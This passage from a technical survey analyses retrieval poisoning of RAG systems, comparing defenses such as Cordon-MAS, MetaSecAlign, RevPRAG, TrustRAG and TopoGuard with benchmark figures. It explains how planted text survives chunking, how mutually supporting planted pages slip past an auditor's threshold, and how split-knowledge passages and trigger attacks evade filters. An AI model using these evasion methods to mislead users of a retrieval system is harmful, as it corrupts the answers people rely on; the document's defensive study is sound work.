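Even a model that notices a problem may not act on it. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told a model to look for contradictions among the documents and ignore suspicious ones. The attack success rate fell from 34 to 24 percent, but they report that the model sometimes identified the contradiction in its reasoning and still repeated the planted claim. The size of this effect is uncertain because they also report that the model said "I don't know" on 82 percent of the poisoned questions, so some responses must have counted as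 both refusals and successful attacks.

### Training the model to ignore commands

Meta's MetaSecAlign trains the generator to treat instructions in retrieved text as information instead of obeying them. Each training example contains a user's request, a document with an injected instruction and two possible replies. The model learns to prefer the reply that carries out the user's request over the one that follows the injected instruction.

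Unlike a classifier that scans documents before indexing, the generator sees the user's question and the planted command together. This could matter for commands that apply only when somebody asks the target question, which DataSentinel often missed in tests by Jin and colleagues. The defender can also keep a document even if part of it looks like a command.

This training offers no obvious protection against false-fact poison, such as the page that gives the answer as 5,000. An injected instruction may also work as a false fact, because a model that doesn't follow an instruction to answer 5,000 still has text in its context that links the question to that number.

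Other training methods deal with false facts directly. Tran and colleagues describe some that train the model on misleading or irrelevant documents so that it learns to extract only what is useful, and others that teach it when to rely on a document over what it learned in training.

### Reading the model's internal state

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of poisoning inside the generator. Just before the model starts its answer, it records the activations, the numbers the model's layers compute, for the last token of the input. A small neural network turns them into a vector and compares it with 100 labeled examples. If the nearest example comes from a poisoned answer, RevPRAG flags the new answer as poisoned.

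Checking for poisoning at the generator can provide evidence of whether planted text is working, which no earlier stage can offer. A filter on the search results can flag a planted page, but it can't determine whether the page will influence the model's answer. In tests with five planted passages per question, RevPRAG detected about 98 percent of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of correct ones. The generators tested ranged from GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to Llama 2 13B.

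The test was easier than real use would be. Tan and colleagues collected activations only from cases where the model retrieved accurate text and answered correctly, or retrieved planted text and gave the attacker's answer. A deployed system will also give wrong answers when no text has been planted, and correct answers when some has. The planted passages may also differ in style from the accurate ones, so the detector may partly be recognizing that style rather than detecting that the model was misled.

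RevPRAG needs access to the model's activations, which rules out most models rented through an API. It also doesn't replace the answers it flags, so the system must refuse to answer or try again with other documents.

### Passing on claims instead of text

Yu and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion from the finding that the model detected contradictions but still repeated the planted claim. They argue that the model that writes the answer should never read untrusted text. Their system, Cordon-MAS, divides the work among four components.

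1. An extractor reads the documents and reduces them to short factual claims, each with its source. The planted court page becomes a record that an NBA court has an area of 5,000 square feet, without any of the surrounding argument.
2. An auditor gives each claim a risk score

$$R = I\,(1 - S)$$

where *I* is how much the answer changes without the claim and *S* is the share of claims from other documents about the same thing that agree with it. It rejects claims that score above 0.65.

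3. A gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, too few or in conflict.
4. A final model writes the answer from the approved claims.

The first step should remove even a persuasive command, because a command isn't a factual claim. Filters at earlier stages pass on the original wording of every document they accept.

In the main test, with 50 questions from each of five datasets, the attack success rate fell from 27.5 to 2.1 percent. Yu and colleagues attribute this to keeping raw text away from the final model, but their results suggest that the auditor matters more. When they removed it, attacks succeeded on 41 percent of questions, although the final model still received only extracted claims, which can contain false numbers from the original text.

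The auditor's formula also shows that the system is vulnerable to planted pages that agree with one another. If a lone planted claim has an influence of 0.9 and no support, it scores 0.9 and the auditor rejects it. If the attacker plants a second page that agrees, and two honest pages give the right figure, each planted claim has support from one of the three other claims. Its score falls to 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6, and it passes. Its influence would probably fall too, because removing one planted claim leaves the other in place. In tests where planted documents supported one another, 63 percent got through the whole system.

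The auditor can't distinguish an honest claim with only one source from a planted claim with only one source. This is probably one reason Cordon-MAS refused to answer 40 percent of questions when there was no attack. Refusing has some value, since the undefended system answered every question and got 47 percent wrong. Of all questions, Cordon-MAS answered about 49 percent correctly and the undefended system about 53 percent.

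The low attack success rate may not be stable either. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims to verify, it was 2 percent in the main test and 26.5 percent in another sample of questions.

### Questions that need several documents

The main objection to reading documents separately is that some answers aren't in any one of them. To work out how many basketball courts would fit on a soccer field, a system might need one page about each. A model that reads either page alone can't answer, so RobustRAG has nothing to count. Cordon-MAS also reads each document alone, and it answered only 40 percent of questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts.

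Xiang and colleagues suggest dividing such a question into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each. This would work for the two areas, but they did not test it, and each simpler question would need enough unpoisoned passages for the correct answer to win its vote. The system could also put several passages in each group. On RealtimeQA, the token-by-token method lowered accuracy by 7 points, and using groups of three removed that loss. But ten passages make only four groups, so two planted passages in different groups can tie the vote. The two pages about playing fields would also have to be in the same group.

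ReliabilityRAG's final model reads the chosen documents together, but its first step drops any document that doesn't answer the question on its own, which would remove both pages. Sampling documents in pairs might keep the two pages together by chance. None of the datasets that Shen and colleagues used was designed to test this.

### Private and recent facts

Like TrustRAG, other defenses that use the model's own knowledge help least with private documents and recent facts, which *TriShieldRAG* (2026) names among the reasons to use retrieval. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, Mistral 7B without retrieval answered 30 percent of Natural Questions correctly but 8 percent of the news questions in RealtimeQA. With retrieval, it answered 69 percent of the news questions correctly.

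Voting helps in some cases because it requires no knowledge of the subject. It works for a news event that many outlets have covered. But a company's parental leave rule may appear on only one page of its handbook. If an attacker plants a second page with a different rule, the vote is tied one to one, and the model has no prior knowledge that could break the tie. ReliabilityRAG would detect the contradiction and keep the higher-ranked page, which may well be the planted one.

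Yu and colleagues conclude that when planted documents support one another, a system needs evidence from outside the retrieved text, such as provenance or a verified database. For the two handbook pages, a record of which one the personnel department approved would be enough.

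## How splitting and joining text changes what a filter sees

Most of the filters described so far read one piece of text at a time, but the pieces change as a document moves through the pipeline. Chunking can break a planted passage into parts that no longer work as an attack. It can also show a filter only part of the passage, and the system may rejoin the parts after the filter has run.

### The chance that a passage stays whole

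Suppose an attacker adds a passage to a long encyclopedia article about basketball. The passage is 60 tokens, or about 45 words, and gives the area of a court as 5,000 square feet. The system splits the article into chunks of *C* tokens, and each chunk repeats the last *O* tokens of the previous one. This overlap helps search because a sentence near a boundary keeps some of its context.

A new chunk therefore starts every *C* − *O* tokens. A passage of *L* tokens fits inside a chunk if it begins at one of that chunk's first *C* − *L* + 1 positions. If the passage is equally likely to begin anywhere, the chance that at least one chunk contains all of it is

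$$P = \min\left(1,\; \frac{C - L + 1}{C - O}\right)$$

as long as the passage is no longer than a chunk. A longer passage has no chance. For a 60-token passage and 128-token chunks without overlap, 69 of the 128 starting positions work, which gives 54 percent. The table shows other cases.

| Chunk size (tokens) | Overlap (tokens) | 60-token passage stays whole | 200-token passage stays whole |
|---|---|---|---|
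| 128 | 0 | 54% | 0% |
| 128 | 32 | 72% | 0% |
| 512 | 0 | 88% | 61% |
| 512 | 128 | 100% | 82% |
| 1,024 | 200 | 100% | 100% |

A passage of *L* tokens is certain to stay whole in at least one chunk if neighboring chunks overlap by at least *L* − 1 tokens. Operators who add overlap to improve search therefore also preserve planted text. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists the settings that some major providers suggest. Microsoft's Azure AI Search recommends 512-token chunks with 25 percent overlap, and LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building RAG systems, defaults to 1,024-token chunks with a 200-token overlap. Either setting keeps every 60-token passage whole.

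The formula applies to a passage at a random point in a long document. A short document that an attacker plants separately, like those in PoisonedRAG, fits in a single chunk at these settings. Many systems also move chunk boundaries to the ends of sentences or paragraphs, so they are less likely to split a short passage.

A poisoned passage that stays in one chunk is more dangerous but also easier to detect, because a filter that reads chunks receives the whole command or claim. Smaller chunks help detection because the command makes up more of the text. A 60-token command is 47 percent of a 128-token chunk but only 6 percent of a 1,024-token chunk, where a classifier may be more likely to miss it.

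### How much chunking weakens attacks

Splitting a poisoned passage can weaken the attack even when both parts remain in the store. If the boundary falls between the words that match the question and the words that state the false answer, each chunk meets only one of the two conditions for a successful attack, so the attack rarely succeeds.

*Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) reported early on that an attacker could design injected instructions to survive chunking. Many later attacks did not account for chunking, and *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often tested them on documents too short to need splitting.

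*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks in a fuller pipeline, using Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the generator. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 88 percent of questions when the system retrieved whole documents, but on 13 percent with chunking and a reranker added. The strongest of the other existing attacks fell from 94 to 32 percent. The paper's own attack, CRCP, which was designed to survive both steps, went from 93 to 92 percent.

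The comparison adds chunking and reranking together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the fall from 88 to 13 percent. If chunking alone caused the drop, it would be among the most effective defenses available, and nearly every system already does it. The chunks were also very small. Nie and colleagues used sizes of 128 to 512 characters, or roughly 32 to 128 tokens at about four characters per token. Even the largest is a quarter of the size that Azure recommends, and a 60-token passage could not fit in the smallest.

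#### Separating chunking from reranking

One of their measures, the signal retention rate, does isolate chunking:

$$\text{SRR} = \frac{\max_{c}\, s(q, c)}{s(q, d)}$$

Here *s* is similarity, *q* is the question, *d* is the planted document, and *c* is any chunk cut from it. A rate of 1 means the best chunk is as similar to the question as the whole document was. The calculation does not include the reranker.

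With 128-character chunks, the median rate was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.81 for CRCP. With 512-character chunks, PoisonedRAG's median was about 0.71, just above the 0.70 at which Nie and colleagues say rerankers reliably keep a chunk. Chunking alone therefore hurt PoisonedRAG badly at the smallest size but much less at the largest.

The main comparison probably used the largest chunk size, because CRCP's 92 percent matches its results at that size, while its results at 128 characters were 80 to 85 percent. If so, about half of the PoisonedRAG documents had a chunk similar enough to pass the reranker, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 13 percent. The reranker may have been stricter than the threshold suggests, or the chunks that passed may have matched the question without containing the false answer, a difference that similarity scores don't measure.

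The figure of 0.32 is also surprising because documents from black-box PoisonedRAG contain the question word for word. By the formula above, a 50-character question at a random position stays whole in a 128-character chunk 62 percent of the time. A chunk that is mostly the question should be about as similar to it as the full document is, so the median should be near 1. Nie and colleagues do not give the length of the planted documents, which might help explain the result.

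Tests of weakened versions of CRCP suggest that both steps matter. In the paper's table, a version that ignored the reranker succeeded on 56 percent of questions, and one that ignored shifts in chunk boundaries succeeded on 61 percent. But the paper's text says ignoring those shifts lowered success by 11 points, while the table implies 31, so it is uncertain how much chunking contributes.

#### Short passages in long documents

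To test their attack, Confundo, Hu and colleagues hid passages of at most 40 tokens inside longer documents and used 128-token chunks, about the size of the largest that Nie and colleagues tested. By the formula, 70 percent of these passages should stay whole. Hu and colleagues also trained the attack to produce text that would still work if a chunk boundary cut it. With Llama 3 8B as the generator, Confundo succeeded on 88 percent of questions about the Harry Potter books.

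AuthChain, the method from *One Shot Dominance*, was the best of the existing attacks in this test. Its passages averaged 115 words, or roughly 140 tokens, so a typical one could not fit in a single chunk. The attack still succeeded on 54 percent of questions, so splitting a passage can leave enough of it to mislead the model.

Without the training for realistic pipelines, Confundo's success rate fell from 88 to 59 percent. The system still retrieved planted text for 91 percent of questions, so most of the loss must have come after retrieval. Splitting the text could have caused this by separating the matching words from the false answer, though the training may also have covered reworded questions.

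A reranker made little difference here. It lowered Confundo's success rate to 78 percent and left AuthChain's at about 55 percent. So the large combined effect that Nie and colleagues found may depend on the particular attacks or on very small chunks.

When Hu and colleagues varied the chunk size, some existing attacks did better with larger chunks, as the formula predicts. Confundo did slightly worse with them, because a 40-token passage has less influence on the content of a large chunk. An operator who enlarges chunks to dilute short passages would therefore help the attacks that use longer passages.

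#### Long documents that repeat their claim

Chen and colleagues found that chunking did not weaken their attack. The attack promotes a product or practice across a whole topic, for instance payday loans as a way to manage debt. It targets systems that use HNSW, a graph index that finds similar vectors without comparing the question with every text in the store. The attacker plants 40 or 60 documents without knowing what users will ask.

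They cut the documents into 512-token chunks that overlapped by 128 tokens and rebuilt the index. In a store of 2 million Wikipedia documents, the attack with 40 planted documents succeeded on 29.5 percent of questions before chunking and 29.7 percent after. The share of questions that retrieved at least one planted text rose from 72.5 to 73.3 percent, perhaps because each long document now supplied more than one chunk.

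The formula appears to predict the opposite if *L* is the length of the whole document, but *L* should be the length of the shortest stretch of text that can do harm by itself, which may be much shorter. Most of the planted documents were 580 to 650 tokens long, so they could not fit in a 512-token chunk. But they named the promoted item eight to ten times, or about once every 70 tokens, so a chunk of that size contains several mentions.

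| Test | Chunk size | Planted text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, PoisonedRAG | about 32 to 128 tokens | length not given | 88% falls to 13%, with a reranker added |
| Hu and colleagues, AuthChain | 128 tokens | about 140 tokens | 54% |
| Hu and colleagues, Confundo | 128 tokens | up to 40 tokens | 88% |
| Chen and colleagues | 512 tokens, overlap 128 | 430 to 650 tokens, claim repeated | 29.5% becomes 29.7% |

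The length of the harmful text relative to the chunk explains most of the disagreement. Chunking can break an attack that needs more text than a chunk holds, but chunks of the size providers recommend hold far more than a false fact or a short command needs. Cutting chunks to 128 characters would not solve the problem, because CRCP still succeeded on at least 80 percent of questions at that size. Chunks that small would also be more likely to separate a legitimate figure from the sentence that names the league.

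### Early and late chunking

Systems usually cut a document into chunks and then embed each chunk separately, which is called early chunking. In late chunking, the embedding model first processes the whole document and computes a vector for each token that reflects the text around it. The system then groups the token vectors by chunk and averages each group to get the chunk's vector. With late chunking, a chunk that says only "the area is 5,000 square feet" gets a vector that also reflects the surrounding article about basketball.

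Nie and colleagues tested CRCP with early and late chunking on Natural Questions, using several retrievers and rerankers. With 128-character chunks and GPT-4o, it succeeded on 80 to 85 percent of questions under early chunking and 70 to 74 percent under late chunking. With 512-character chunks, it succeeded on 89 to 94 percent under early chunking and 89 to 90 percent under late chunking. They explain that late chunking mixes the rest of the document into each vector, which weakens a signal the attacker concentrated in one place.

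That benefit is modest and appeared only with very small chunks. The attack also scored each chunk separately while optimizing the text, so an attacker who prepared for late chunking might do better.

Late chunking could help an attack that early chunking breaks. If a boundary separates the false figure from the words about basketball, early chunking gives the figure a vector with little connection to the question. Late chunking restores that connection, just as it does for honest text. Nie and colleagues tried late chunking only on CRCP, so their results don't show how it would affect ordinary planted passages. Late chunking doesn't help a filter that reads the words of a chunk, because the words stay the same.

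### Harmless pieces that mislead together

An attacker can also split text deliberately. Suppose one planted page gives an arena's floor area as 5,000 square feet, and another page mentions that the floor is the same size as an NBA court. Neither page states the area of an NBA court, but a model that reads both can infer the wrong area.

#### InceptionRAG

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested an attack of this kind by planting two passages per question in systems that retrieved ten, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the generator. The table shows how often the model gave the false answer after different filters removed suspicious passages.

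| Filter | What it looks for | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.0% | 90.3% |
| AVFilter | passages that draw unusual attention from the model | 72.3% | 75.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG's graph | contradictions between answers | 56.5% | 78.6% |
| RAGForensics | passages that a language model judges malicious | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| FilterRAG | a high density of keywords | 40.6% | 15.3% |
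| RAGDefender | suspicious groups of passages | 28.9% | 24.4% |

These rates overstate the effect of splitting alone, because Zhang and colleagues also added short endings that presented the passages as verified or told the model to connect them. Without the endings, and with no filter, the attack succeeded on 42 percent of Natural Questions and 66 percent of HotpotQA questions. The endings resemble injected instructions, so a classifier that reads one chunk at a time might recognize some of them, but none of the five filters was a dedicated command detector such as PromptGuard or DataSentinel.

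The separate pieces can also be false. In the paper's main example, the passages lead to the false conclusion that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup, and one of them says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament. A defender who checked that passage against a reliable source would find the error without noticing how the passages connect.

This kind of attack may work better against more capable generators. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 46 percent of the time with Llama 2 7B and 88 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning ability, since a weak model often fails to connect the two passages. Answering from each document separately prevents the model from connecting them, but they found this also lowers accuracy on legitimate questions that need several documents.

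#### Checking the combined text

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *TopoGuard*, consider a harder case they call a split-knowledge attack, in which every piece is true as well as harmless and only the combination misleads. They wrote 50 examples with help from GPT-4o mini and gave the documents directly to Llama 3 8B, without a retrieval step. The model gave the false answer in 17 cases and declined to answer in 18. With documents that supported the correct answer, it was right in 48 of 50.

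Joining the retrieved documents before filtering them may not be enough to catch attacks split across those documents. Dahal and Xiong tested this approach with four existing filters on 10,000 split-knowledge attacks built from HotpotQA. The filters scored between 50 and 58 percent at ranking attacks above harmless text, where guessing gives 50.

This result is weaker evidence against filters than it seems. Three of the four filters, including two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, classify hateful or otherwise unsafe content, and a set of true statements contains none. The fourth, Llama 3 8B prompted to recognize split-knowledge attacks, caught none of them, but a stronger model might do better. The test does show that giving a filter the complete text is useless if the filter is designed to detect something else.

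#### How TopoGuard works

TopoGuard looks for a gap between the topics of the retrieved documents. It treats each sentence as a point in a graph and links it to the four sentences most similar to it. The weight of a link is the cosine similarity of the two sentences, with negative values counted as zero. The method then computes the matrix

$$\mathbf{L} = \mathbf{I} - \mathbf{D}^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{D}^{-1/2}$$

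where **I** is the identity matrix, **W** contains the weights and **D** contains the total weight of the links at each sentence. The second-smallest eigenvalue of **L**, written *λ*₂, indicates how well the graph holds together. It is zero if the graph consists of separate parts and rises as the links between the parts grow stronger.

Take two documents with three sentences each. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that every sentence has a link to every other, with similarity *a* inside a document and *b* between documents. Then, as long as *b* is smaller than *a*,

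$$\lambda_2 = \frac{6b}{2a + 3b}$$

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.3, *λ*₂ is about 0.95. If *b* drops to 0.1, *λ*₂ falls to about 0.46, which TopoGuard treats as more suspicious. The recommended version also checks which names the sentences share, because documents that belong together often mention the same person or place.

The table shows the percentage of attacks each method detected when its threshold was set to flag 1 percent of harmless cases. MuSiQue is a collection of questions that each require two to four linked facts.

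| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B as a judge | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average similarity of all sentences | 20.1 | 2.4 |
| TopoGuard with shared names | 32.6 | 5.6 |

Even the best of these methods misses two thirds of the attacks on HotpotQA and nearly all of them on MuSiQue. Dahal and Xiong explain that legitimate MuSiQue questions often connect distant subjects, so the gap between topics is a poor sign of an attack.

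The test set also favors TopoGuard. Dahal and Xiong created each attack by replacing one of two honest documents with another that was relevant to the topic but had little connection to the remaining one, so they built in the gap that TopoGuard is designed to detect. They did not test whether these attacks misled a model. The 50 examples they did try on a model included a text that bridged the two subjects, which could narrow the gap. The detection rates may therefore not apply to attacks that mislead a model.

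When the replacement came from the documents most similar to the honest one, the version with shared names detected only 1.4 percent of attacks. The arena example is probably such a case, since both pages are about basketball courts. TopoGuard also can't replace a filter that checks single passages, because with one PoisonedRAG sentence among six, the version without shared names did slightly worse than guessing.

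Dahal and Xiong state a theorem that the error rate shrinks exponentially as the number of sentences grows. The theorem assumes that attacks and honest documents have clearly different levels of connection, but the MuSiQue results contradict this assumption. They describe one step of the proof as heuristic, because the links in such a graph are not independent.

### Text that returns after a check

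Some systems search small chunks but give the generator more text than the search matched. In parent-document retrieval, the system finds a small chunk and passes on the larger section or document that contains it. Other systems add the chunks immediately before and after the match. Both methods supply context that a small chunk lacks, but if a filter checks only the match, poisoned text around it can reach the generator.

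If a filter checks only the matched 128-token chunk and the generator receives the whole 1,024-token parent section, the filter has checked an eighth of what the generator receives. A planted passage elsewhere in the section doesn't need to resemble the question. For example, an accurate chunk about the dimensions of a court can meet the retrieval condition, and a false figure for the court's area two paragraphs later can meet the generation condition.

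Adding neighboring chunks also rejoins passages that chunking has cut. Suppose a system with 128-token chunks and no overlap adds one chunk on each side of the match. The generator then reads 384-token windows, and the windows around two consecutive chunks share 256 tokens. By the formula, a 60-token passage now has a 100 percent chance of being whole in at least one window, up from 54 percent without the neighbors. The same is true of any passage up to 257 tokens long, so adding neighbors removes most of the protection that small chunks offered.

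Deleting a suspicious chunk from the search index may not remove its text from the pipeline. If the pipeline keeps the parent document, a match elsewhere in that document can bring the text back. The deletion has to cover every copy that the system might pass on.

Systems that build a graph of facts can create text that appears in no source. In one common design, a language model extracts names and relationships from the chunks, combines them and writes summaries of related groups. If one chunk describes the arena's floor as 5,000 square feet and another equates it with an NBA court, the summary might state the false conclusion outright, in a sentence that the filter never checked when it approved the two chunks.

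Such a summary puts the false claim in one place, where the defender can check it against the league's rule book before any user asks about it. But the summary should keep links to all its sources, because without them nobody can trace the error to the page that introduced it.

### When to scan

The first scan should come before chunking, while the defender still has the original file and can look for hidden text. Scanning for commands also works better before chunking because the scan doesn't have to follow the boundaries chosen for search. A classifier that can read only 512 tokens at a time still needs the document split into pieces, but the defender can make those pieces overlap generously. With an overlap of 200 tokens, every passage of up to 201 tokens appears whole in at least one piece. The system doesn't have to embed or store these pieces, so the overlap doesn't affect search.

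This scan also covers parent documents and neighboring chunks, because the generator can receive only text that the classifier has already scanned. Scanning the chunks for the same commands would add little, unless the operator no longer has the original documents. Methods that compare chunks by embedding, such as CleanBase, still have to run after chunking.

A filter that runs at question time should read the text after any expansion, exactly as the generator will receive it. If the filter checks only the small matches and the system then adds the surrounding text, the model receives text that was never checked. The filter may also need a new threshold when the amount of text changes. Dahal and Xiong found that a TopoGuard threshold set on six sentences flagged 5.2 to 6.5 percent of harmless cases, instead of the intended 1 percent, when the context grew to ten sentences.

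Summaries need their own scan when the system writes them, because the scan of the original documents could not have covered them. When true statements mislead only in combination, a filter could first detect the problem in the assembled prompt. Detection rates so far are too low for an operator to rely on a filter at that stage, so limiting who can add documents remains important even when every document looks harmless.

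## Which stage catches which attack

Most results come from separate experiments with different attacks, generators and scoring rules, so a 10 percent attack success rate in one may mean more or less protection than in another. A fair comparison requires testing defenses from several stages against the same planted documents, which few studies have done.

### Three stages against nine attacks

Jin and colleagues compared CleanBase, which looks for tightly grouped documents in the store, with two other store filters and with defenses at later stages. They ran nine attacks on six document stores. The system passed five documents to the generator, and without a defense about 90% of these came from the attacker.

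Five of the nine attacks use a command, worded in various ways. Two are the black-box and white-box versions of PoisonedRAG, whose documents contain no command. GASLITEing tunes a document to match many questions, and Phantom's documents match only questions that contain a trigger word. The table gives the average attack success rate across the stores, in percent, for six of the attacks.

| Defense | Stage | Plain command | Override command | PoisonedRAG, black-box | PoisonedRAG, white-box | GASLITEing | Phantom |
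|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.5 | 77.3 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 74.2 | 40.2 |
| PromptGuard | store | 5.0 | 5.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 | 5.0 | 15.5 |
| DataSentinel | store | 59.3 | 22.3 | 52.0 | 55.2 | 47.5 | 39.8 |
| CleanBase | store | 6.3 | 5.7 | 8.3 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| TrustRAG | search results and generator | 9.2 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| MetaSecAlign | generator | 30.7 | 38.8 | 39.8 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 36.0 |

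MetaSecAlign, the generator trained to ignore commands in documents, cut the success rate of plain commands by nearly two thirds. It cut that of black-box PoisonedRAG, which doesn't use commands, by only a quarter. Some of that smaller reduction may come from the underlying model rather than the training, since an operator who adopts MetaSecAlign also switches to a version of Llama 3.1 8B. MetaSecAlign hardly helped against Phantom, even though Phantom's documents contain a command, along with text tuned to make the model obey it.

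PromptGuard has the lowest rates for plain and override commands, but partly because it flags more than a quarter of harmless documents.

How the stages rank depends on the attack. Black-box PoisonedRAG had a success rate of about 10 percent or less against both CleanBase and TrustRAG. The white-box version had a success rate of 10.7 percent against TrustRAG and 29.5 percent against CleanBase. On Natural Questions alone, it succeeded on 1 percent of questions with TrustRAG and 73 percent with CleanBase.

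CleanBase misses many of the white-box documents because they are less similar to one another. TrustRAG probably has an easier task because it only sorts the few documents the retriever returned. Planted text made up 1 percent of what remained after TrustRAG's filter, compared with 34 percent after CleanBase.

This difference doesn't show in the average over all nine attacks, which is about 9 percent for both CleanBase and TrustRAG and 10 percent for PromptGuard.

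The two-point gap between CleanBase and TrustRAG on black-box PoisonedRAG is probably not meaningful. TrustRAG let through less planted text (1.1 percent of the retrieved documents, against 4.5 percent for CleanBase), yet attacks succeeded against it more often. On FiQA, CleanBase removed every planted document that contained a plain command, and the system still gave the attacker's answer on 12 percent of questions. Since no planted text was left, those answers must be mistakes by the generator or by the model that judged them. Attack success rates of around 10 percent in this experiment may therefore be no different from zero.

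### When planted text stays but the attack fails

Against the plain command, on average, 79.4 percent of the documents that remained after TrustRAG's filter were the attacker's, but the attack succeeded on only 9.2 percent of questions. Against the other eight attacks, less than 2 percent of the remaining documents were the attacker's. The table shows the results for the plain command in each store, in percent.

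| Store | Planted share, no defense | Planted share, TrustRAG | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 94.8 | 87.2 | 95 | 2 |
| HotpotQA | 99.8 | 99.0 | 95 | 8 |
| FiQA | 99.2 | 97.0 | 99 | 7 |
| ArguAna | 79.8 | 0.0 | 22 | 6 |
| SciFact | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99 | 14 |
| FEVER | 97.8 | 93.2 | 97 | 18 |

Jin and colleagues don't explain the pattern, but their description of the attacks suggests a reason. The other command attacks draw on several wordings, but the plain command has only one, so the five documents planted with it for each question are presumably identical. TrustRAG's filter starts by dividing the retrieved documents into two groups, and it can't divide five identical documents.

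The ArguAna results support this explanation. About four fifths of the documents retrieved there came from the attacker, so the results usually included a genuine document that could form the other group, and TrustRAG removed all the planted text. The HotpotQA figures are also consistent with it. If 99 of 100 questions retrieved five planted documents and one retrieved four, the planted share would be 99.8 percent. If TrustRAG then removed the planted documents for only that one question, the share would fall to 99.0 percent.

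The attack still failed because TrustRAG's second stage checks the documents against the generator's memory. On most of these questions, every retrieved document was planted, so a correct answer could come only from that memory. The filter did almost nothing to stop the plain command. The defense relied almost entirely on the generator's memory, which could not have supplied an answer found only in a private document.

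ReliabilityRAG reduced the share of planted documents to 49.8 percent, far below TrustRAG's 87.2 percent, but the attack still succeeded on 85 percent of questions. ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other, and when nearly all the documents are copies of one command, that set consists of the attacker's documents. It doesn't check the set against the model's memory. These results come from Jin and colleagues, who wrote their own version of ReliabilityRAG because the code was not public. They ran it only on Natural Questions with the plain command, which took 20.5 hours.

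A defender who monitors only how much planted text reaches the generator would therefore rank these two defenses the wrong way round.

### Thirteen attacks and seven defenses

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested a wider set of attacks. Seven are meant to make the system give a chosen false answer, three to make it refuse to answer, and three to make it refuse only when the question contains a trigger. Each kind of attack had 100 target questions per dataset. The benchmark excluded questions on which the system gave the attacker's answer even without an attack, which should reduce the background errors seen in the CleanBase experiment. The generator, GPT-4o mini, received five texts.

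The seven defenses are spread less evenly across the pipeline. Paraphrasing rewrites the user's question before retrieval. One older filter rejects texts with high perplexity, and another rejects texts with unusually long vectors. InstructRAG, RobustRAG and AstuteRAG act at the generator, and TrustRAG combines a filter with information the generator learned in training. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions, in percent.

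| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts (black-box PoisonedRAG) | 62 | 60 | 5 | 31 | 57 | 58 |
| Command to give a false answer | 94 | 94 | 3 | 28 | 41 | 42 |
| Command to refuse | 85 | 85 | 1 | 53 | 7 | 8 |
| Command to refuse, with a trigger | 99 | 100 | 2 | 49 | 4 | 8 |

TrustRAG withstood all the attacks. The perplexity filter and the filter on vector length had no effect. The system ranked texts by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so attackers gained nothing from longer vectors. With paraphrasing as the defense, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 62 percent of the time.

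The generator defenses ranked differently depending on the attacker's goal. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG nearly eliminated forced refusals but let most false facts through. A model allowed to use information from its training can detect that it has the answer despite text meant to make it refuse, but a plausible false fact gives no similar sign that something is wrong.

RobustRAG did better against false answers. This is surprising, since nearly all of the five retrieved texts were planted and its guarantee holds only when clean texts outnumber planted ones. Planted text may be less persuasive when the model reads each piece alone. RobustRAG did worse against commands to refuse, probably because it counts only the answers that the texts produce and has nothing to count when most of them produce a refusal. RobustRAG also causes too many refusals by itself. The Phantom attack had no effect on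 the undefended system, but with RobustRAG the system refused to answer 14 percent of the questions used in that attack.

A system can still answer many questions incorrectly when the attack success rate is low. Without an attack, the undefended system answered 82 percent of the targeted questions correctly. Under black-box PoisonedRAG, it answered 68 percent correctly with TrustRAG and 43 percent with RobustRAG.

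According to the benchmark, filters that detect poisoned text have little effect. Its results support this for filters based on perplexity and vector length, but it did not test a classifier that detects commands or a method like CleanBase that compares documents across the store. The attacks could also have been stronger. GPT-4o mini wrote the PoisonedRAG texts, and when GPT-4.1 wrote them instead, the attack's success rate against the undefended system rose from 62 to 84 percent, but the defenses were not tested against these stronger texts.

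#### The similarity measure

The choice of similarity measure at the embedding stage greatly affected some attacks. On Natural Questions, Phantom never succeeded with cosine similarity but succeeded on 97 percent of questions with the dot product. The success rate of BadRAG, a similar trigger attack, rose from 35 percent with cosine similarity to 81 percent with the dot product. Black-box PoisonedRAG barely changed, at 61 percent with cosine similarity and 63 percent with the dot product.

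Phantom and BadRAG tune their text against the retriever, so they can exploit vector length, while black-box PoisonedRAG only repeats the question. Jin and colleagues used the dot product, which depends on vector length, and this may be why Phantom worked in their experiment.

#### More correct texts in the store

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also tested stores with added texts that support the right answer, five per target question in one version and 30 in another. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions, in percent, without any defense. The CorruptRAG-AK attack uses text that reads like general knowledge.

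| Attack | Original store | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 62 | 11 | 3 |
| Command to give a false answer | 94 | 16 | 8 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88 | 50 | 20 |
| Command to refuse | 85 | 3 | 2 |

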